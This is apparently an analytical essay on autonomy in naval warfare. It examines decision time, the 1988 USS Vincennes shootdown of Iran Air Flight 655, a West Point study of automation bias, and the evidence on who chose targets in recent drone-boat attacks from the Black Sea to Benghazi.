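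Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition of this kind could push militaries into automated warfare in which accidents spiral before people can intervene. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, predicting that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators. It suggests that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control. In the example, A would ask B to keep its operator and would presumably have to accept the same condition. Neither navy could easily check that the other had complied, because a boat that waits 30 seconds before firing looks the same whether an operator or a timer causes the delay.

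"Inevitably" seems too strong. B can keep its boats farther away, screen them with decoys, or accept some losses. Because the boats carry no crew, B can let the other side shoot first much more easily than the captain of a crewed ship could. Removing the operator also creates risks, since a boat that fires in two seconds may hit a ferry or one of B's own vessels.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes a related objection, that militaries want weapons that work and that they control, so they have reasons not to hand decisions to unreliable software. But he is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic. In their 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues expected states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons, which would include armed boats. The restraint is therefore probably weaker for conventional naval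 drones than for nuclear weapons, and weakest for cheap vehicles that a navy expects to lose.

### From fast fights to early escalation

The 2019 paper also describes how faster machines could make a whole war more dangerous. Autonomous systems react more quickly than people, so a force that relies on them may win more of its small encounters, which together could speed up the campaign. The other side's leaders may then fear that they will lose before they realize they are losing. They could respond by putting forces on higher alert, letting commanders in the field decide when to use certain weapons, or striking first. Each response makes it easier for an accident to escalate.

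At a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster. He adds that leaders under time pressure tend towards quick, intuitive judgements when they most need slow, deliberate ones. Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, also create that pressure, but he thinks AI is different because it combines speed with the temptation to hand the judgement to a machine.

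There are good reasons to doubt parts of this argument. A war can unfold slowly even if individual encounters are fast. A navy might lose ten boats in a minute and still need 50 hours to move its ships 1,000 nautical miles at 20 knots, which gives governments about two days to talk. Horowitz also points out that countries already plan for sudden conventional defeat. The prospect may therefore not make them panic.

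Doubt about the weapons could also slow leaders down. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarises an article in which Horowitz argued that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that uncertainty could discourage one, because an attacker cannot be sure how reliable its own systems are or how the other side's will react. The review also covers Caitlin Talmadge's research on military technology in the Cold War. She found that new technology rarely created a reason to escalate by itself and more often accelerated pressures from politics and strategy.

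Her finding is the closest thing here to historical evidence, but it comes from an era when people still made most of the decisions that software could now make. Horowitz concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question for AI. His argument gives navies a reason to be careful about how quickly their boats respond to an ambiguous contact, but it does not show that merely using such boats makes war more likely to escalate.

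### Where automation adds time

People often say that autonomy leaves less time for decisions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will have this effect in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues think autonomy can also give leaders more time. Software that sorts through large amounts of sensor data could show them that no surprise attack is under way, and an opponent who knows they have this software has less reason to try one. Horowitz also argues that recognizing a missile launch faster could "buy back time" for the person deciding.

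Both effects fit the formula. What matters is which task the software takes over, and for which side.

| Change | Case | Decision time before | Decision time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confirms the track in 5 s, not 30 s | Missile | 23 s | 48 s |
| Software prepares the weapons, so acting takes 15 s, not 30 s | Missile | 23 s | 38 s |
| A sentry USV 20 nautical miles ahead reports the attacker | 35-knot boat | 7.6 min | 42 min |
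| The attacker's software brings in five boats together | 35-knot boat | 7.6 min | 1.5 min per boat |
| Software makes the decision to fire | Any | As in the first table | None |

In the first three cases the machine works faster and a person gets more time to decide. The sentry helps most because the attacker is slow. Each extra nautical mile adds 103 seconds against the 35-knot boat, but only about six seconds against the missile. If a jammer blocked the sentry's message, the captain would have only the original seven and a half minutes, or less if the crew had stopped watching closely because they trusted the sentry.

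Autonomy can therefore give people more time to decide, but these gains can disappear. Software that reports more contacts also produces more false alarms. In the earlier base-rate example, fewer than one in eleven of the classifier's alarms was real. If it flagged a dozen boats at 5 nautical miles, the captain would have only 38 seconds for each. A commander may also give up the extra time by opening fire earlier, perhaps sensibly, to allow a second shot if the first misses.

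An opponent can also cancel the gain. Suppose the defender cuts confirmation to five seconds, which raises its decision time against the missile from 23 seconds to 48. If the attacker then buys a missile that flies at 450 metres per second, the decision time drops to 21 seconds, slightly less than before either side spent any money. In a footnote, Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation that speeds up a response may give one side more time if only that side has it, but may do harm overall if both sides have it.

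In some kinds of naval warfare, the speed of the software hardly matters. To attack a missile submarine, a force has to detect it, classify it, locate it precisely and track it until an armed vessel or aircraft gets within range. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green say this can take hours or even days. If the nearest armed ship is 30 nautical miles away and travels at 25 knots, it needs 72 minutes to get there, and a government could use that time to decide whether to attack. Arming the tracking vehicle with a torpedo would remove those 72 minutes.

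## How people judge with little time and machine advice

People who have several minutes to decide may still fail to check the right thing. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The official investigation received data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, so Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, could compare the system's second-by-second record with what the crew believed.

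### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The crew of USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark by mistake the year before, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian aircraft. When the airliner took off, Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats for about four minutes, and the ship entered Iran's territorial waters during that fight.

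The table gives times in UTC, three and a half hours behind local time, and the airliner's distance from Vincennes in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 ft, with a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every aircraft from Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | Checked the airline timetable |
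| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 ft | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Reported a military code and began calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Held fire on the captain's decision |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Began telling the captain that the aircraft was descending |
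| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Fired two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft |

### What the crew misread

The F-14 report came from a misread signal from a transponder, the device that answers a radio query with a code identifying an aircraft. Flight 655 sent only a civilian code, and the ship's main system recorded it correctly. But the identification supervisor was also using a separate indicator, which picked up replies from a fixed distance and did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it pointed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from there. Fogarty concluded that the indicator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The timetable did not reveal the mistake, because Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

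The altitude error is harder to explain. Flight 655 climbed throughout its flight, yet in the last minute an operator repeatedly reported over the voice circuit that it was descending. He may have misread his console, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. Three other crew members supported his account, but they could hear his reports and may have been influenced by them. One altitude that crew members remembered, 7,800 feet, matched the airliner's height as it fell after the missiles hit.

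The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner that had heard no warnings would have kept flying, just as a fighter ignoring them would. American ships sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency that, according to the task force's own briefing, airliners would not answer. The pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The captain of Vincennes also ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning, which a fighter pilot could detect but an airliner normally could not.

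### How the captain used his time

Captain Rogers learned that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. By then, nearly half the time between its detection and his decision had passed. He was also directing the gunfight. The forward gun had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear that books and equipment fell from the desks.

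The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited roughly 80 seconds before turning the firing key, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. That was long enough for somebody to read the aircraft's altitude several times, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show it. Altitude appeared only on small read-outs at individual consoles. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him and did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," the adviser told investigators, explaining that he had reacted to reports from people he trusted.

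Operating the controls also took attention. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar, while the officer who had to authorise it repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. That officer had not completed the formal qualification for his post.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had little time left. Crist's view seems more plausible, since Rogers had already held fire once for lack of evidence, and a correct report would have given him another reason to wait.

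The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew had recognised it as a regular civilian flight. The airliner was not flying towards Sides, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it shows that people with similar data could reach a different judgement.

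### The West Point experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than the alternatives.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The investigation does not support this. Aegis recorded the right altitude and code, but Crowe noted that it was never advertised as able to identify aircraft types and that people had to make that judgement. The crew trusted one machine reading that belonged to another aircraft, overlooked several correct ones and relied mostly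 on each other, so neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias fits the case well.

The experiment tested how future army officers respond to advice. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. They were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

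Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

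The results below for AI advice come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check it.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

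The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and beliefs about it. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, do not overlap. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was not (4.6%), but whether it was described as an AI or a person made almost no difference. The public group responded little to either description.

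The practice scores complicate the comparison. With two possible answers, the public's 52% is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment helps, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart, one before AI chatbots became widespread and the other after. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it.

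The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number in which cadets would have received any AI advice at all (236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with advice in about 44% of them, gives about 519). The public's total fits the same pattern. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, it would count a cadet who kept a correct first answer as rejecting correct advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

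Even the firmer result covers only one kind of mistake. The test could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no alert, such as when software never shows an operator a hostile boat. The cadets also had seven seconds to decide at a screen with nothing at risk, which is a different kind of pressure from what a captain faces in a gunfight.

### Why a veto may not be a judgement

A veto can be almost worthless if the person holding it has too little information. The regional commander, aboard a ship in Bahrain, had the authority to stop Vincennes from firing. But he had no working data link and knew only what the cruiser's crew told him by radio, that an F-14 was approaching. He approved the firing within about a minute, on condition that the crew warn the aircraft first. An operator ashore would be in much the same position if an armed USV sent the words "hostile craft" without the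 picture or sonar recording they were based on.

The same errors then reached the public. Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. It was actually climbing inside the corridor.

People can also miss an important message when there are too many others. So many people were using the main voice circuit on Vincennes that it degraded, and the crew had to keep switching circuits. When one officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand, and the engagement went on. Someone supervising several drones could face a similar problem, particularly if most of the alarms are false, as in the earlier base-rate example. If alerts arrive every 15 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to check, the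 supervisor cannot check them all.

People also get used to what usually happens. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, so a crew issuing warnings had reason to expect a military aircraft. A reliable machine can have a similar effect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 200 correct recommendations may look less carefully at the next one.

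Fear of blame can push in the same direction. Psychologists generally find that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, but a warship's captain has a duty to defend the crew. After the attack on Stark, the navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A captain who waited and lost the ship would have had to justify waiting. Neither Rogers, who decided to fire, nor any other officer or sailor was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memorandum released with Fogarty's report instructed Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure he had issued.

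An operator whose uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is alone at sea has no crew to protect, but is under pressure to protect one if the USV is guarding a crewed ship.

### Training, displays and practice

Many of the faults on Vincennes had practical remedies. Fogarty recommended that the navy look at showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm important reports, particularly ones that arrive just before the captain has to fire. These changes would have addressed both the false F-14 report and the false descent, and reading a clear display takes only a few seconds.

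Training probably helps too, but it has to include the hard part of the task. Vincennes had the navy's highest readiness rating and had completed three exercises on the rules of engagement in May 1988. That month its crew also practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines, but they told friend from foe mainly by an encrypted military transponder code, which airliners do not send. They had therefore practised recognising friendly military aircraft, but on 3 July they had to recognise a civilian one. Fogarty suggested flying some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises, so that crews would also practise holding fire.

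A short course on AI might not be enough to prevent automation bias. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that this bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to check a machine's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For an armed USV, an independent check would mean showing the operator the camera picture before the software's label, or asking for the operator's own identification first, as the West Point experiment did. Both methods would use some of the decision time, so they suit slow contacts better than missiles.

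Removing the machine would not necessarily have saved Flight 655. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, and crews without such aids have made many mistakes, as they did in the Swedish submarine hunts. But correct data would not have made automatic firing safe, because people still have to choose the rule that the software applies. The ship's stated plan was to shoot down any aircraft identified as an F-14 if it kept coming and reached 20 miles. Software following this plan would have fired about 80 seconds before Rogers did.

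## What combat has shown so far

The Vincennes investigators had the ship's own data tapes, but outsiders studying the naval drone attacks since 2022 have mostly had to rely on short videos, satellite photographs and statements by the governments involved. This evidence establishes that uncrewed craft can hit ships in port, and it supports the claim that they helped push a fleet out of its main base. However, outsiders can rarely tell from it whether a person or a machine chose the target.

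### Ukraine's surface drones in the Black Sea

TRT World reported that Ukraine has fought Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and sea drones because it has practically no fleet left. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) runs a family of explosive drone boats called Sea Baby. Odessa Journal credits the agency's surface drones with hitting 11 Russian warships and the Crimean Bridge, which connects Russia to the peninsula it has occupied since 2014. The tally appears to be the SBU's own. It doesn't separate sunk ships from damaged ones, so it is a better guide to how often the boats reached their targets than to what Russia lost.

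The evidence that the fleet moved is firmer. According to TRT World, Russia shifted many vessels from Sevastopol, the fleet's base in Crimea, to Novorossiysk in mainland Russia, out of reach of Ukrainian strikes. The boats' contribution to this move is less clear. The SBU claims that its Sea Babies drove Russian ships and submarines out of Sevastopol's bay, as Euronews reported, and gCaptain (2026) also credits explosive boats. TRT World credits both boats and missiles, which seems fairer because a Ukrainian cruise missile damaged a submarine at Sevastopol in September 2023, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, and the barriers that protect a harbour from boats do not stop missiles.

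The fleet could still attack Ukraine after the move. By late 2025 Russia had four submarines at Novorossiysk, three of which could fire the type of Kalibr cruise missile it was using against Ukraine's power grid. But Russia had lost much of its control over the western Black Sea, and Odessa Journal says the SBU's attacks helped reopen the route for Ukraine's grain exports.

Ukraine has also sent the boats against merchant ships. Online.ua's *SBU and Navy staged a bombing of Russian tankers under sanctions* reports Sea Baby attacks on two tankers, Kairo and Virat. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU’s Sea Baby maritime drone hits russian shadow fleet tanker Blue* reports that another Sea Baby hit the stern of the tanker Blue near Yalta, in Crimea, and that the ship tried and failed to fight it off. If so, somebody aboard noticed the boat in time to respond, which few accounts of these attacks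 mention.

This campaign offers the best evidence of human control. Operators steer the boats over the two-way satellite links that Sutton described, and Russia has targeted those operators. The Security Service of Ukraine says in *SSU detains enemy mole preparing attack on Sea Baby and Magura* that it detained a serviceman from the Ukrainian navy's drone brigade who was supposed to tell Russia where the boats' operators were based, where the navy stored the boats and which routes they took. Russia would have had little reason to look for the operators if the boats did not depend on them. This does not show what a boat does if it loses its link on the final approach.

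### The submarine at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 the SBU announced that an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby had hit a diesel-electric Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. It claimed that the submarine had suffered "critical damage" and was out of action. Ukrainian officials called it the first time an underwater drone had disabled a submarine. The Black Sea Fleet acknowledged an attack but denied any damage to its ships or submarines, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

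An explosion certainly took place. Ukraine released a video of a large blast beside a pier, and Reuters matched the layout of the piers to Novorossiysk. The video does not show the drone, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Ukrainian Underwater Drone Allegedly Damages Russian Kilo Class Submarine*, so the evidence that it travelled underwater is largely Ukraine's own account. Kyiv Post reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, accepted that an underwater drone was used and that the submarine was critically damaged. The institute relied partly on satellite imagery, which can't show a hull below the waterline.

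The photographs support both sides. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* describes a broken corner of the pier next to the submarine as support for the Russian denial, though "by no means conclusive". Russian social media channels that follow the navy also reported no damage, according to TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, and Russia released footage of a submarine at its berth.

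Later images are harder to reconcile with the denial. Kyiv Post's *Satellite Pix* reports that four days after the attack the submarine had not moved and appeared to be leaking oil. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reported that on 19 January 2026 Mark Krutov, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published an image showing it in the same position 35 days after the strike. By then the Russians had towed away the submarine beside it.

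Krutov estimated that the explosion took place 20 metres from the submarine. Militarnyi's *After the Drone Strike, Russians Failed to Tow the Damaged Kilo-Class Submarine* responds that another 10 to 15 metres of the stern are underwater, where a satellite can't photograph them. If Krutov measured to the visible part of the stern, the blast may have been only 5 to 10 metres from the hidden part, which includes the propeller and rudder.

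Some damage therefore seems likely. An underwater explosion that close could bend a propeller shaft without marking the visible hull. Five weeks is also a long time to leave a working submarine at a berth the enemy has just hit, although submarines stay in port for routine reasons too. Ukraine's navy spokesman argued that repairs would be difficult because they would have to be done above water, where the submarine could be attacked again. No public evidence supports the stronger claim, which Novaya Gazeta Europe attributes to the SBU, that the drone destroyed the submarine.

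The SBU has not explained how much control people had over the drone. Kyiv Post writes that operators "drove" it past the harbour barriers, which suggests remote steering, but does not describe a link that would work underwater. The drone may have been out of contact when it reached the pier. People could still have chosen this submarine before launch, because it was at a known berth. If the drone was out of contact and its target was chosen in advance, this attack is the closest of these cases to an underwater vehicle acting on advance authorisation.

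### Clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz

In April 2026 US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, announced that underwater drones would help clear mines that Iran had laid in the Strait of Hormuz. Two American destroyers, USS Frank E. Peterson and USS Michael Murphy, had already passed through the strait to start setting up a safe route. ExecutiveGov calls the operation the biggest real-world test of uncrewed mine clearance so far.

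Its account does not include the names of the vehicles or how many mines they found, destroyed or missed. The announcement is good evidence that commanders thought the vehicles useful, but it doesn't show how well they worked. The navy's sponsors gave a little more detail about the result at Umm Qasr, 23 years earlier.

ExecutiveGov also does not say who decided which objects to destroy. The drones probably searched while people reviewed the images, as in earlier operations. Of the weapons in the strait, presumably only the mines could attack without a person deciding to at the time.

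### The American strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three Corsair drone boats hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM described the strike as the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). ExecutiveGov, citing the trade outlet DefenseScoop, reported that the boats struck a small Ghadir-class submarine hanging beside the pier.

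The Pentagon released video of the attack, so there is little reason to doubt that the boats reached the port. The extent of the damage is less certain because Barrett and gCaptain both rely on the American account and give no independent assessment.

The attack is also limited evidence of how such boats would fare alone. According to gCaptain, they were part of a wave of strikes in which fighter aircraft, warships and aerial drones hit air defences, coastal radar sites and small boats. CENTCOM has not published the order of the strikes. If the radars were hit first, the base may have had very little warning of the Corsairs, and their getting through would be less impressive than if the radars had still been working.

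Iran had general warning of an attack, since President Trump had declared the ceasefire of 8 April over and the United States had already resumed its strikes. But knowing that an attack is likely doesn't help a crew identify a particular boat. Five weeks earlier, a Corsair had picked up two American airmen whose helicopter had crashed off Oman and carried them to a spot where another helicopter could lift them out. An observer on the Iranian coast could not have told from the hull alone whether a Corsair was on a rescue, a surveillance patrol or a one-way attack.

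gCaptain reports that a Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, but CENTCOM has not said which mode it used. In either case, people almost certainly chose the target, because it was a fixed facility. It is unknown whether anyone could still have called off the boats in the last few minutes, for instance if a civilian vessel had come alongside the pier.

### One drone boat against another

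*First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 12 September 2026) reported Ukraine's claim that one of its drone boats had destroyed another, presumably Russian, with a machine gun. This is one side's claim about a single fight, so it deserves caution, particularly the word "first".

Some Ukrainian boats carry a remote weapon station, a gun mount that an operator can aim from elsewhere, so the gun does not imply that software picked the target. Whether a person or software aimed it, the shot carried less risk to life than most because neither boat had a crew. The risk is lower only if the shooter has correctly established that the other boat is empty. The same shot at a small craft in waters with fishing boats would need much more care.

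### The corvette at Benghazi

The clearest evidence of a drone boat sinking a warship in port comes from Benghazi, in eastern Libya, where the Russian corvette Merkury sank on 22 November 2026. The ship was 343 feet (105 metres) long, entered service in 2023 and carried a crew of about 90. It had been in port for several days to refuel and take on supplies, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). Satellite images show it intact at its berth on 21 November and capsized the next day, with only the bow above water (Altman and Rogoway, *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea*, 2026).

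At first, only analysts and anonymous sources attributed the attack to Ukraine. Local people had photographed a disabled boat, which Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, recognised as a Ukrainian Sargan-3000, called the Sea Baby-II in SBU service. The next day President Zelensky confirmed that Ukraine had carried out the attack, and the SBU published video from the boats. Sutton identified the boat before Ukraine said anything, so his identification independently supports Ukraine's account.

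Russia has neither confirmed nor denied the loss. The Kremlin's spokesman said the Defence Ministry was dealing with the matter and would provide information if it saw fit, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The ministry had not commented when Fakti.bg's *The Russian Navy No Longer Has a Safe Haven* appeared.

#### How many boats took part

Ukraine says it used seven boats. Two Libyan military officials said at least four boats were stopped short and two hit the corvette, according to CBS News' *Russian warship struck by suspected Ukrainian sea drones at Benghazi naval base*. Another boat hit a cargo ship later that day, so the officials' account is compatible with Ukraine's count.

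Other Libyan figures do not match. A television channel said naval and air forces had destroyed at least 12 more boats off the city, and Kommersant put the number of interceptions above 20. Ukraine has a reason to understate its failures, and the Libyan forces have a reason to overstate their interceptions because they had just failed to protect a visiting warship.

How well the defence worked depends on which count is right. If Ukraine sent seven boats, the defenders stopped more than half and still lost the ship. If the defenders intercepted more than 20, they stopped nearly all of the boats, and Ukraine had to send a much larger force to get two through. The video and the one photographed boat aren't enough to establish the number.

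#### Where the boats came from

The SBU says that a "mothership" carried the boats to the area and launched them, but it has not named the vessel or said where it was. The Libyan officials said instead that the boats came from a base that Ukrainian forces run in western Libya, which a rival government controls. The Kyiv Independent's *'No safe routes'* reports that Ukraine and that government signed a secret deal in 2025 giving Ukrainian forces access to drone launch sites. A third report said the boats came from Albania, which denied it.

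In *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, Altman and Rogoway think it more likely than not that Ukraine used a mothership, but note that Ukraine might have good reason to mislead. Without knowing the launch point, outsiders can't work out how long the boats were at sea or how long anyone had to notice them.

#### Casualties and the second ship

Al Jazeera's sources said the explosion killed Russians and Libyans, but did not say how many or whether the Libyans were aboard the ship or nearby. Libyan officials told the Associated Press that at least ten people were wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea*. The article also says that, on video, the blast appears to have set off missiles in the ship's launch cells. The harm to people on the quay may therefore have depended as much on the ship's weapons as on the boats' explosives, and an attacker would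 have to estimate the effect of those weapons before sending the boats.

Hours after the attack on the corvette, a boat struck a Russian-linked cargo ship outside the port. Rescuers evacuated the crew. Early reports identified the ship as the Ascalon, but on Monday the SBU said it was the Angara, a similar-looking ship. Both ships had reportedly carried Russian military cargo. Nothing public suggests that the attackers confused them, but the early reports show how easily people can misidentify a ship even when they have photographs.

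Eastern Libya's government has opened a joint investigation with Russia and appealed to the United Nations. The UN's mission in Libya has asked for an independent investigation, Cook (2026) reported in *How Ukraine destroyed Russian warship from 1,000 miles away*. An inquiry that included Russia would have access to the wreck, but Russia has an interest in the result.

### Attacks on ships at sea

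The Benghazi attack was one of several far from the Black Sea, and the evidence for the others is weaker. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine struck five vessels linked to the Russian military in 12 days. One was the cargo ship Sparta II, which caught fire in the Gulf of Finland on 21 November. Meduza attributes the attack to Ukraine, but The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine had not claimed responsibility. The burning ship drifted into Finnish waters, and emergency crews from Finland, Estonia and Russia helped fight the fire.

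In March 2026, drone boats in the Mediterranean reportedly struck the Arctic Metagaz, a Russian-flagged tanker carrying more than 60,000 tons of liquefied natural gas. Russia blamed Ukraine, and Libyan officials said Ukrainian forces in western Libya were responsible. This attack has no equivalent of the before-and-after images of a berth that made the Merkury's loss clear.

Reports of "drone attacks" on ships also mix different weapons. Ukraine hit the tanker Qendil in the Mediterranean in December 2025, but with aerial drones. Early accounts of the Sparta II attack mention a drone but do not establish what kind. Counting every such attack as evidence about naval drones would overstate what is known about them.

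The attacks at sea matter because a person or a machine has to pick out the target, a ship under way, from other traffic. The cases of the Ascalon and the Angara show how much can depend on identifying the right ship.

### Barriers and warning

Russia responded to the first boat attacks with layers of barriers across its harbour entrances and around its ships, and later gave the Crimean Bridge similar protection. A video from 2023 shows floating booms stopping a Ukrainian boat at Sevastopol. Benghazi had no such barriers when the Merkury was there. A day after the attack, satellite images showed about two dozen small boats lined up to close off that part of the harbour.

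Besides stopping explosives, a barrier gives guards more time to identify an approaching craft. It stops fishing boats and attack boats alike, so nobody has to identify a craft first, and a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. But if Kyiv Post is right that Sub Sea Baby passed the barriers at Novorossiysk, a harbour also needs defences below the surface.

Russia put a radar on a gas platform in the Black Sea to watch the air and the surface of the water. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says in *Using naval and aerial drones, SSU destroys enemy radar station and depots* that it destroyed the radar with an aerial drone and a sea drone. Losing a radar far from the coast leaves defenders with less warning of an attack, and so less time to decide how to respond.

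The SBU also says it prepared for the Novorossiysk attack by destroying an Il-38N patrol aircraft at an airbase. According to the agency's *New details of unique special operation*, this was the only Russian aircraft of its type in the Black Sea that could have detected the underwater drone on its way in. The SBU has released video of the strike, but its claim about what the aircraft could detect is hard to check. If the claim is true, the port's defenders lost their best chance of a warning before the drone arrived.

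Nobody has published how many minutes of warning the defenders had in any of these attacks. Those at Benghazi had some, since the SBU says its boats came under attack from the air, sea and land, and a video appears to show Libyan forces firing at one of them. The cargo ship's crew should have had hours of general warning, because the corvette had already sunk when the second attack came. The warning was not enough in either case, and a defender who knows that boats are coming may still have only seconds to respond to one that gets through.

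### Who or what chose the targets

The time available to choose a target varied much more between these cases than the sophistication of the boats did.

| Target | When people could have chosen it | What is public about control during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Russian ships in the Black Sea | Before launch or over a video link | Operators and satellite links |
| Submarine at Novorossiysk | Before launch, at a known berth | A press account that operators "drove" the drone |
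| Facility at Bandar Abbas | Long before launch | The boats can run autonomously or under supervision |
| Drone boat, September 2026 | Probably only after detection | Nothing that shows who or what aimed the gun |
| Merkury at Benghazi | During its several days in port | Video from the boats |
| Angara off Benghazi | Possibly before launch | Video from a boat |

A boat in the Benghazi videos must have sent the footage of its final approach over a link before it exploded, so somebody ashore or on another vessel could have been watching. But the footage can't show whether that person could still turn the boat away, or whether software was steering it by then.

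The wording of official claims does little to show whether software or an operator found the target, because military agencies often write about weapons as if they acted alone. The SBU said that its boats "located the targets, and struck them", which could describe software that recognised the corvette or an operator who found it through a camera.

Software may have chosen some targets, despite the lack of evidence that it did. Governments keep such details secret, and jamming gives them a reason to let software handle the last stretch of an attack. They also have little reason to publish video of a drone boat hitting the wrong vessel, so the released footage can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

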